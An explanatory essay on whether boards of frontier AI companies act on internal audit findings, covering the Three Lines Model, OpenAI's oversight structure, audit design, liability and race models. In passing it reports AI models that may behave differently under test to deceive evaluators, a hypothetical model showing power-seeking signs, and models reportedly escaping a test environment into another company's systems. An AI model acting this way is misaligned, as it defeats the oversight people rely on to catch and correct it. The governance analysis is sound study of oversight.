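# Whether boards of frontier AI companies act on audit findings that threaten the business

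## Who decides, who checks and who is told in an AI company

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. These companies earn more the sooner they release a new model. Several have also published a safety framework, a set of rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before work continues. The commercial and safety aims conflict when a test finds a failing shortly before a launch, and someone has to decide whether to delay it. The board of directors has the final say within the company. It oversees the company, can replace the chief executive and is legally responsible for overseeing risk.

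People disagree about whether a board would use that last word when doing so would lose the company money or market position. The dispute is partly about incentives, but much of it is about what directors hear, from whom, and how late. They hear most of it from senior management, the executives who run the company day to day and report to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett (2024) points out that directors without an executive post work only part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, and that executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. Schuett treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board (the principal) answers for the risk while the executives (its agents) hold the information about it.

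### The Three Lines Model

The usual corporate remedy is to have some employees check on others, and to give one group of checkers a direct line to the directors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, sets this out in its Three Lines Model. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, it published the current version on 8 July 2026, with boards as the main audience. The lines are:

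1. Those who build. Managers and operating staff own the risks of their work and run the controls. At an AI company these would be the researchers who train a model and the teams that launch it.
2. Those who monitor and challenge. Specialists in risk, compliance or safety lend expertise to the builders and question what they do.
3. Those who give the board independent assurance. Assurance is an evidence-backed statement, to a board or to the public, that controls do what the company claims they do. Inside a company this is the job of internal audit.

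The model is voluntary, and the IIA accepts that the law does not require every organisation to have an internal audit function. Schuett reports that most listed companies still use the model and that it is especially popular in finance.

The risk-management writer Norman Marks criticizes the IIA's three lines model in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. He recalls IIA leaders telling him in 2013 that they meant the model to explain where internal audit stands, not to be a structure for companies to copy. He also objects that the 2026 wording defines the second line so broadly that information security and finance belong to two lines at once. An AI company would face the same problem with a safety team that both designs a model's safeguards and tests them.

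Internal audit reports functionally to the board and makes no management decisions, according to Mims's summary of the new text in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026). In most companies the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, takes findings to the audit committee, a small group of directors who oversee the accounts, the controls and the auditors. Schuett contrasts this role with that of the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large a risk is. The chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that estimate, and might report, for instance, that the method behind it is flawed.

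People often use "internal audit" for any check that a company carries out on itself. In corporate governance it means a particular team, independent of senior management, that checks whether risk controls work and reports to the board. This stricter sense is the one that matters for boards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether the company's risk managers follow the framework. These reviews are probably useful, but they are not internal audit, because lawyers and compliance staff ordinarily answer to management.

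Outsiders also check AI companies. A third-party audit is a check by an organisation that the company neither owns nor controls. Schuett counts METR, a non-profit that has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as such an auditor, though METR regards itself as a research organisation. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company for a period, with access to its systems and staff. All of these checkers, internal or external, can be captured, meaning that the people they scrutinise gain influence over them.

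### One finding on its way to the directors

Suppose that two weeks before a launch, an engineer discovers that a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons fails when the user writes in a less common language. An auditor would call this failure a finding. A recommendation would be to hold the launch until the filter works in every supported language. A company can agree with the finding but reject the recommendation.

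The engineer tells a team lead, who passes it to the safety staff. They repeat the test and estimate how bad the gap is. Their report goes to whatever panel advises on releases, and then to the chief executive, who can fix the filter, delay the launch, or leave the gap and bear the risk, which is called risk acceptance. Accepting the risk may be sensible, since no product ships without known faults. If the risk is serious, though, the directors ought to hear of it, usually through a committee, and they can let the decision stand or overrule it. Any order from the board then goes back down the same chain to the people who run the filter.

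If the company has internal auditors, the finding has a second route to the board. The auditors can sit in on meetings, interview the engineer, read the test results and report what they learn to the board's audit committee without the chief executive's permission.

The finding can come to grief in three places:

- Suppression on the way up. The team lead sits on it, a manager threatens the engineer, or an executive summary shrinks "the filter fails" to "some gaps remain". The directors never learn of the failing in a form they could act on.
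- Inaction by the board. The directors know, and they let the launch go ahead unchanged.
- A remedy not carried out. The directors order a fix, and the company delays it, does half of it, or marks it complete when it is not.

On launch day, an outsider can't tell whether the board never heard about the filter, whether it knew and went ahead, or whether a remedy lapsed. Only the second case, board inaction, bears directly on whether directors will give up money for safety. A board that never heard about the filter needed better information and can't be said to have refused to act. Better information would do much less for a board that already knew. Where the remedy lapsed, the company needed someone to come back six months later and test the filter again.

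### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure starts with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews the evidence on each release covered by the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, the group can recommend release, ask for further testing, or conclude that the safeguards fall short and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group. That person also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

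The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees safety and ranks above the chief executive. Under the 2025 text, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation into a charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit public benefit corporation that the charity controls. (A public benefit corporation has a stated public purpose alongside its duties to shareholders.) Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safety measures, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, describes this as in effect a right of approval. If the committee must approve a release, the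 launch cannot go ahead until it agrees, but if it can only reverse the chief executive's decision, the launch goes ahead unless the committee knows enough to object and does so. It is hard to tell from outside which applies in a given case because, as Not For Private Gain complains, OpenAI has not publicly described what it counts as a safety and security decision.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and it tightened its procedures afterwards. Its latest account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, provides for a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording doesn't require the step that matters most here.

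The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said the committee had met no pushback. The committee can therefore delay releases, at least when nobody resists. But the public does not know when or why it acted, and so cannot tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI's business much.

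The committee may also lack independence. The Foundation has 11 directors, and all but two also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to the critics' page *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The other nine have to put the charity's mission first as Foundation directors and weigh investors' interests as company directors, although the agreed terms require them to consider only the mission on safety matters. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he would serve on the safety committee, and that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

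He and his colleagues do this part-time. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. A committee without staff learns only what management chooses to send it, so management can suppress findings before they reach the committee.

Below the committee, the Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee the most serious risks under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so "the board was told" can refer to three different groups of people at OpenAI.

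### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Schuett described two other companies in 2024. Anthropic had a Long-Term Benefit Trust that could elect and remove some of the company's directors, which gave the trust only indirect power over a particular release. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which he thought was mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles for AI. At that time, both companies, like OpenAI, had committed in their safety frameworks to pause development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities.

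Ownership also matters. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors have the last word and are also responsible for a search engine and an advertising business. Meta's directors are in much the same position with its social networks. In companies like these, a safety finding has to pass through more levels to reach the board, where it competes with more business for attention. Schuett's examples of governance structures do not include Meta or xAI. His descriptions of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also not a reliable guide to who can stop a release there in late 2026, given that OpenAI has entirely reorganised since he wrote.

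### Whether these companies have internal audit

In the same article, Schuett concluded from public information that frontier AI companies did not seem to have an internal audit function, a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. He allowed that they might have these without publicising them, or under other names.

An OpenAI team is building internal audit "from the ground up", according to the company's undated job notice *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*. As advertised, the job covers AI risks, including model governance, monitoring and human oversight, and involves reporting to executives, regulators and the board. A companion notice, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers financial reporting, treasury, payroll and regulatory compliance.

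It is less clear whether internal audit's findings would reach anyone able to stop a release. OpenAI advertises both posts under Finance, but that alone proves little. Who receives the findings matters more, and the company does not name a committee in either notice. If it follows ordinary practice, the auditors will report to the audit committee of the for-profit company. Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, is to chair that committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. A different committee, in the Foundation, has the power to halt a model, so a finding about a broken safeguard would have to pass from one committee to the other. OpenAI does not mention internal audit in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so that document does not explain how this would happen.

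Stock-market filings might eventually answer some of these questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to list their shares, according to the news report *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*, but the public can't learn anything about internal audit from a confidential filing. The planned listing may also explain why OpenAI wants auditors, since much of the second job notice reads like preparation for outside shareholders. Schuett's finding is too old to show whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have an internal audit function today.

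Almost no internal audit reports from AI companies are public, so outsiders have had almost no chance to see how a frontier AI company's board responds to an audit finding. They have had to rely instead on safety reviews before a release, warnings from staff, and evaluations by outside organisations. A safety review may go no further than the chief executive. A staff warning may come from one person without an auditor's access or authority, and an outside evaluator may see only what the company agreed to show. The public record also probably overrepresents failures, because people leak and sue over warnings that a company ignored, while a board that quietly held back a launch may never mention it. A case can count as evidence for or against boards only if it is clear what kind of warning was given and whether it reached the directors or stopped with the executives.

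## The view that a well-informed board will act on audit findings

Schuett makes the fullest case for internal audit at AI companies. He argues that part-time directors depend on the executives they oversee. Asking sharper questions doesn't help directors much when the same executives answer them. He proposes giving the board its own source of information inside the company, a team that auditors like to call the board's "eyes and ears".

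On this view, directors who know about a serious failing will usually act on it. The law makes them responsible for overseeing risk, and a rushed release can be expensive. Schuett gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023. The share price of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell 9%, wiping out about $100 billion in market value. If that is typical, a board that delays a faulty model is often protecting the business. But investors could see Bard's mistakes at once. If a failing is hidden from them, such as a weak safeguard against help with biological weapons, the share price may not move until someone exploits it.

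Schuett also points to OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign after an outcry. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett admits that it is hard to know what internal audit would have changed, but the episode shows that a board may take drastic action when it distrusts what management tells it, and that directors who do so can lose their seats.

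### What the auditors would examine

Schuett would have auditors check the company's evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. He sees four ways in which these can mislead:

- Staff may never have tested for a particular capability. Auditors would look at how staff choose their tests, and ask industry bodies what other developers test for.
- Results from a laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use. Auditors could try to predict later results from the first batch, which would show decision-makers how far to trust them.
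- The people who build a model often test it too, and they want to release it. Auditors would sit in when staff discuss a worrying result and challenge any reading that looks too kind.
- A model might one day deceive its testers by behaving differently under test. Auditors with enough technical skill could look for this themselves.

To assess security, the auditors could hire outsiders to attack the company's systems. They could also check whether its engineers follow recognised standards for secure software. Schuett cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND suggesting that frontier AI companies could not then defend themselves against the most capable attackers.

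An audit of the company's safety framework is probably the most useful check for a board. Once a company has promised to pause when its safeguards fall short, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because a pause would be so expensive. Schuett fears that they will treat the framework as a formality. Auditors who attend the meetings and interview the staff could tell the board whether the company follows its framework. Without them, directors may believe that the framework works when the company has never put parts of it into practice.

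Auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't answer to management. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer could also show them material too dangerous to send outside. The auditors could then take the case to the board. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for internal audit, and it would work only if the engineer believed the auditors were independent.

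Specialists in AI safety and governance have broadly favoured measures such as internal audit. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed experts on 50 practices, including internal audit, and found a very high level of agreement overall. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) But the researchers thought agreement would probably have been lower if they had specified how to carry out each practice. Experts can also support internal audit without expecting boards to act on the findings.

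Research on other companies is a little more informative. Schuett lists studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls, less fraud and lower perceived risk. But well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors, which could explain part of the association. None of these outcomes measures whether boards give up revenue because of an audit.

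### Auditing the model, its systems and its governance

Schuett left open how a company would build such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through the choices, starting with what to audit.

An audit of the model checks whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its classifiers (filters that block harmful answers) withstand attempts to get round them. It gives the most direct information about danger, but it is also the most expensive kind of audit, needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Its results go out of date quickly because attackers keep finding new methods. Even a perfect classifier would not stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

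An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills for this, and the results stay valid longer because these systems change more slowly than attacks do. The audit can show whether the company would notice a successful attack on its filters, but not how often attacks succeed.

Governance audits are the cheapest of the three kinds. Auditors read documents and interview people to find out whether the right people made a decision with the right information. But a company with sound committees may still have broken controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known security flaws unpatched until hackers exploited them. They think no single kind of audit is enough, and suggest spreading the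 three kinds over time to disrupt releases less.

### Staff and access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or split the work between them. Employees learn how the company really operates, can follow a problem until someone fixes it, and can keep secrets within the company's own security. But outsiders may say that the company is checking its own work, and an auditor recruited from the safety team could end up checking controls they helped design.

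An outside firm can start quickly, has practised methods and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, has to take sensitive material outside, and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in outside specialists for particular audits, although someone then has to decide who is responsible for each finding. Companies can also change their arrangements as they grow. Monzo, a British bank, had fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

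Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need. Some of that information is dangerous in itself at an AI company, so Gomez and colleagues ask what auditors could still do with less access to it.

| Information | Examples | If auditors can't see it | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | They can't plan audits properly or judge who decides what | Low |
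| Procedural | Procedures, system documents, evaluation methods | They can check the stated policy but not the design of the control | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | They can't tell whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | They can't audit the model, and can audit its systems only weakly | Highest |

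Evidence of how staff work in practice is easy to undervalue. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but it took audits of the actual work to reveal that staff systematically failed to follow them.

A company can let auditors examine technical material in a sealed environment from which they can't copy anything, or it can limit how much they see and for how long. OpenAI set limits of the second kind when it gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, restricted access to the hidden reasoning of two of its models. If a company refuses both options, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check. A director who sees that phrase in a report should ask who refused the access.

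### Why a yearly audit goes stale

Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year and safer areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so a year after an audit the company may have released three more models. A finding that a filter worked may then describe a product that hardly anyone still uses.

The rest of the company and the threats it faces also change quickly. Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new teams may not follow the procedures the auditors checked. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. In November it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The risk ranking in an audit plan written in August would probably have been too low by the end of the year.

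A stale audit also makes it more expensive for the board to act. Directors who learn of a failing before a launch can delay the launch, but if they learn of it six months later, they have to restrict or withdraw something that customers already pay for.

Repeating the full audit every quarter would help, but each one takes weeks and pulls engineers and safety staff away from their work. Such frequent audits are rare even in other high-risk industries, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas and the aftermath of serious incidents. A quick, narrower review takes six to eight weeks, which is up to half the time between releases and too long for a fault that an engineer discovers two weeks before a launch.

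The other option is continuous auditing, in which software checks logs and settings automatically. It could catch a problem almost immediately and would disturb staff the least. However, it is expensive to build, it gathers a lot of sensitive data in one place, and the software itself has to be audited. It also suits monitoring and access controls better than questions of judgement. Yearly audits remain reasonable for governance, where committees and powers change more slowly. Whatever the company chooses, it can easily revise the audit plan every few months, since that mostly takes the chief audit executive's time.

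### A worked example, from audit plan to board paper

A hypothetical company has a filter that is supposed to stop its model from helping with serious cyberattacks. Its safety framework requires staff to attack the filter before every release to test whether a determined user can defeat it.

Gomez and colleagues provide templates for most of the following steps. The auditors start with a risk register, in which a catastrophic cyberattack by an outside user scores highest. They trace how such an attack could happen and identify the safeguards that should prevent it: the capability tests, the filter, the monitoring, the response team and the release decision. Each could be audited. The chief audit executive proposes 100 days' audit work on the filter in the second quarter, and the board approves the plan.

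The auditors first ask whether the test is well designed, and find that it is. They then ask whether staff carried it out, and request the results for the model now on sale. The safety team sends a folder of good results, but one auditor finds that the version number in the folder doesn't match the version customers use. The auditors learn in interviews that engineers retrained the filter three weeks before the launch and nobody repeated the attacks.

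The new filter might work perfectly well. The finding is that nobody knows, which gives management room to argue. The auditors' paper for the board might look like this:

| Part of the paper | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | The company released a retrained cyber filter without testing it against attack. The safety framework requires that test before release. |
| Impact | The company does not know how often the filter fails, and it broke a published commitment. |
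| Recommendation | Test the filter within 14 days. Restrict the model's cyber features until it passes. Block any future release whose test records don't match the model. |
| Management response | Agrees to the block on future releases and will test the filter next quarter. Refuses to restrict the features, because the old filter passed and large customers depend on them. |
| Owner | Head of safeguards |

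Without the audit, the directors would probably have read in the launch summary that filter testing was complete. They now have a specific choice between upsetting some large customers for two weeks and leaving an untested filter in place for months.

### What happens when management accepts the risk

In the example, management has accepted a risk. The IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in effect since January 2025, contains professional rules for this situation, but they are not law.

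The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) prints the new rules beside the old ones. If auditors and managers can't agree about a finding, both sides can state their positions, and the auditors don't have to change the finding without a valid reason. The auditors then check whether management does what it promised. When managers miss a deadline, the auditors must get and record an explanation, and the chief audit executive must judge whether senior management has accepted too much risk "by delay or inaction".

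Under Standard 11.5, a chief audit executive who concludes that management has accepted a risk beyond the company's risk appetite or tolerance must raise it with senior management. If that does not resolve the matter, the audit executive must take it to the board.

The escalation ends with the board. The IIA states that resolving the risk is not the chief audit executive's responsibility, and its guide to the 2017 version of the rule, *Standard 2600*, leaves the board to decide how to deal with management. Auditors may not disclose confidential information outside the company unless they have a legal or professional duty to. If the directors side with management, the auditors have done their job and the filter remains untested.

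The 2017 rule required chief audit executives to speak up about risks that might be "unacceptable to the organization". The 2024 rule refers instead to the organisation's appetite or tolerance for risk, and its weakness is that the company sets those limits itself. Precise limits make breaches easy to identify, and Gomez and colleagues suggest examples such as zero tolerance for helping anyone build biological weapons. But if a company has written down only that it takes safety seriously, a chief audit executive will find it hard to prove that management has accepted too much risk.

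### Friction, capture and scarce skills

Schuett concedes that researchers and executives may find auditors annoying, that some may resist audits for fear of what the auditors will find, and that audits may slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, and Schuett suspects that auditors would have found flaws in the methods and added weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the company. That is a fair answer to people who only find audits tiresome, but a weaker one for a company whose competitor is about to launch.

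Capture is a more serious problem. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and a later section looks at evidence that auditors come under pressure to change findings. His list of what good audits need, adapted from research on IT auditing, includes support from senior management, so auditors need time, answers and goodwill from the people they are checking. In the worked example, an auditor might lower the finding from "high" to "medium" after a friendly conversation, and the directors would then see it in an appendix. Schuett proposes adding outside checkers to address this.

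The third limit is that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Internal auditors have traditionally focused on finance, and Schuett found no established method for auditing a frontier AI company. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. An auditor without the technical background might have accepted that folder of good results and reported that the filter had passed, which would have been worse than no audit. Training should ease this shortage over time, but it would do little about capture.

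Schuett does not think these limits outweigh the benefits, and he is probably right about informing a board. Even a partly captured team with patchy skills gives directors something to compare with the executives' account. But the company may want auditors mainly for appearances. Schuett himself notes that the first AI company to set up internal audit would get most of the good publicity.

### Information without power

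One objection is that auditors can tell a board about a failing but can't make anyone fix it. This limit matters most when the directors already know about the problem and would rather launch than fix it.

In his account of GPT-4, Schuett leaves much to the directors. He writes that auditors would "presumably" have told the board about serious flaws in OpenAI's methods, and that the board "might have started an investigation", which might have produced better methods and a fresh assessment. Internal audit can take only the first of these steps, informing the board, and Schuett does not claim otherwise. He thinks AI companies will eventually need regulation because voluntary measures won't be enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many AI companies have signed, already calls for reports to the board on how well the company manages the most serious risks.

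Defenders of internal audit can reply that directors find it harder to refuse a recommendation when their refusal is recorded. A board that hears vague reassurance never has to decide anything. Once the auditors escalate a finding, directors have a document describing the failing, its rating and the recommended remedy, and they have to respond. The IIA suggests meeting minutes, or a memo if the conversation was private, as evidence that the auditor raised the matter. The same record would show what the directors heard and when, so none of them could later say that nobody had told them. Later auditors could also consult it. One check that Gomez and colleagues propose is reading the unredacted board minutes to see whether the company released anything despite unresolved safety concerns.

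This reply is plausible, especially for boards that are busy or inattentive. It is less convincing for directors who sincerely believe that a delay would let a more reckless competitor take the market, since they can record that reason in the minutes in good conscience. The minutes are also normally private, and the prospect of a record may encourage executives to get the finding softened before it reaches the board.

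In the worked example, the directors could record that the old filter passed, that the risk is within the company's tolerance and that the tests will take place next quarter. The auditors would have followed every rule, and the company would keep selling the model with an untested filter.

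## The view that a well-informed board may still put business first

The directors in the worked example had read the auditors' finding, and they still left the filter untested. People who distrust boards would expect this, because they think the problem is directors' incentives, and a better report would inform directors without changing those incentives. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, predicted that market forces would push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of the harms fall on outsiders, so the company doesn't pay for them, and a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

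### When a selfish board says yes

Suppose the directors care only about the company's money and weigh a risk by its average cost. They will follow a recommendation only if

Δp × L × s > C

where:

- Δp is the fall in the probability of an accident if the company follows the recommendation
- L is the total harm the accident would do to everyone
- s is the share of that harm the company itself would bear, through damages, fines and lost business
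- C is what the delay costs the company.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Fixing a safeguard would cause a delay costing $2 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophic accident by 1.5 percentage points. The accident would do $1 trillion of harm, of which the company would bear 5%, or $50 billion.

On average, the fix prevents $15 billion of harm (1.5% of $1,000 billion). The company would bear only $0.75 billion of that harm, so the board declines to spend $2 billion on the fix.

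A perfect audit report would not change this decision, because the directors already have the right numbers. They would act only if the company bore more than 13.3% of the harm. If a competitor is about to launch and the delay would give it a lead, C might rise to $10 billion, which would raise that threshold to 66.7%.

An audit does change the decision when the directors have badly underestimated the risk. With s at 5% and C at $2 billion, the company breaks even when the fix cuts the risk by 4 points. Suppose the directors had assumed a cut of 1.5 points. If the auditors show that it is 6, the company's expected saving rises to $3 billion and even a selfish board agrees to the fix. If they show that it is 3, the board still declines, even though the cut is twice what the directors assumed. Schuett's case for internal audit is therefore strongest for risks that could seriously hurt the company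 and that its directors have underestimated.

The rule ignores what users lose by waiting for a useful product, which Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) include in *AI Safety and Competition*. In their model, a company can deploy at once or first run a beta test, a limited trial that gives an imperfect signal of whether the product is safe. They find that a company without competitors has the right incentives when the ratio of the harm others bear to the harm it bears equals the ratio of users' benefit to its profit. In the invented example, others bear 19 times as much harm as the company, so a 5% share would be about right only if users gained $19 for every dollar of profit. If users gained one dollar for every dollar of profit, the company should bear half the harm. Making it bear all of the harm would make it too cautious, because it collects only half of the benefit.

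### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company may take too little care to prevent harm greater than its assets, because it can't lose more than it has. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

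In the invented example, a company with $50 billion to lose could bear at most 5% of the harm. If the accident were twice as bad, the company would still lose only $50 billion, so it would have no more reason to prevent it. The threat of damages therefore does the least to prevent the largest accidents.

The biggest AI companies now have more than $50 billion to lose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. If Anthropic could lose only that money, it could bear at most 13.1% of the cost of the hypothetical accident, just short of the 13.3% needed.

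But shareholders would also lose the value of their shares. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that estimates before the sale valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. If an accident would destroy a company worth that much, cutting the chance of it by 1.5 percentage points is worth $30 billion to the shareholders. Their board should refuse the delay only if it would cost more than 1.5% of the company's value. A company this large has a good selfish reason to prevent accidents that would ruin it, though it might survive many accidents that are terrible for other people.

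The board's decision also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays nothing if it took proper care. Suppose the fix cuts the risk from 5% to 3.5%, and courts would regard it as proper care. Under strict liability, the company saves 1.5% of $50 billion, or $750 million, as before. Under negligence, it saves the full 5%, or $2.5 billion, and so accepts the $2 billion delay. The decision rule assumes strict liability, so it may be too pessimistic about companies that fear a finding of negligence. However, Shavell assumes that everyone knows how much care is enough, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

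Insurance could make up for a company's lack of assets, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. A person with $30,000 in assets who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend 70% of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers forcing companies to insure or to hold enough assets. Both can improve safety, but asset requirements may shut out some companies with too little money, and insurance makes a company less careful when the insurer can't observe its precautions. An insurer of AI companies would probably need its own audits. Anthropic warns investors that it may not have adequate insurance, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

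### The race to be first

Competition mostly affects C, the cost of delay. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions.

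The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. Otherwise there is a disaster. A team's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and its AI works
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that reduces its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, because no one benefits unless the AI works. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and the expected loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. When every team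 chooses this level, no team can do better by changing only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows the capability of all teams. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all teams know everyone's |
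|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning by playing safe. This can reverse when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ (the relative importance of capability) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

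The race is also more dangerous when teams have information about capabilities than when they have none. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, and so does a leader who sees a competitor close behind.

Every team in the model knows its own safety level exactly, as if it had a perfect auditor, and chooses the danger anyway. The model therefore illustrates the pessimistic view of boards well. It is not an argument against safety audits, because the information in the model is about capability.

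The model is also very simple. It has one race with one winner, and no team can slow down in response to a competitor doing so. Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers, courts and regulators, and treat each team as a single decision-maker with no board or managers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) fills some of these gaps with a model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain market size, companies keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

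Choi and colleagues find that two competitors may both deploy too early, even though they would make more money in total by waiting. This is more likely when the first to deploy keeps a larger share of the market. But they also find that a company may hold back to let its competitor take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. They assume that a company can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which wouldn't be true if a thief had copied the model's weights.

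Selfish companies can sometimes slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can each stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where another step adds more risk than profit (both measured as rates), because whoever stops first can count on the other to follow. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. But when the companies only half trust each other, finding out faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

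*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again. The companies care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end. They race when the risk of disaster is low, and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When the risk is high enough, racing regardless of the danger is no longer profitable. Holding back becomes harder if a company can build up a lead in secret before it releases anything.

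This matters for the decision rule because a board that could see its competitor pausing might face a delay cost of $2 billion instead of $10 billion. Its own auditors can't tell it what the competitor is doing. But both models have only two companies, and neither has a board that might disagree with its executives.

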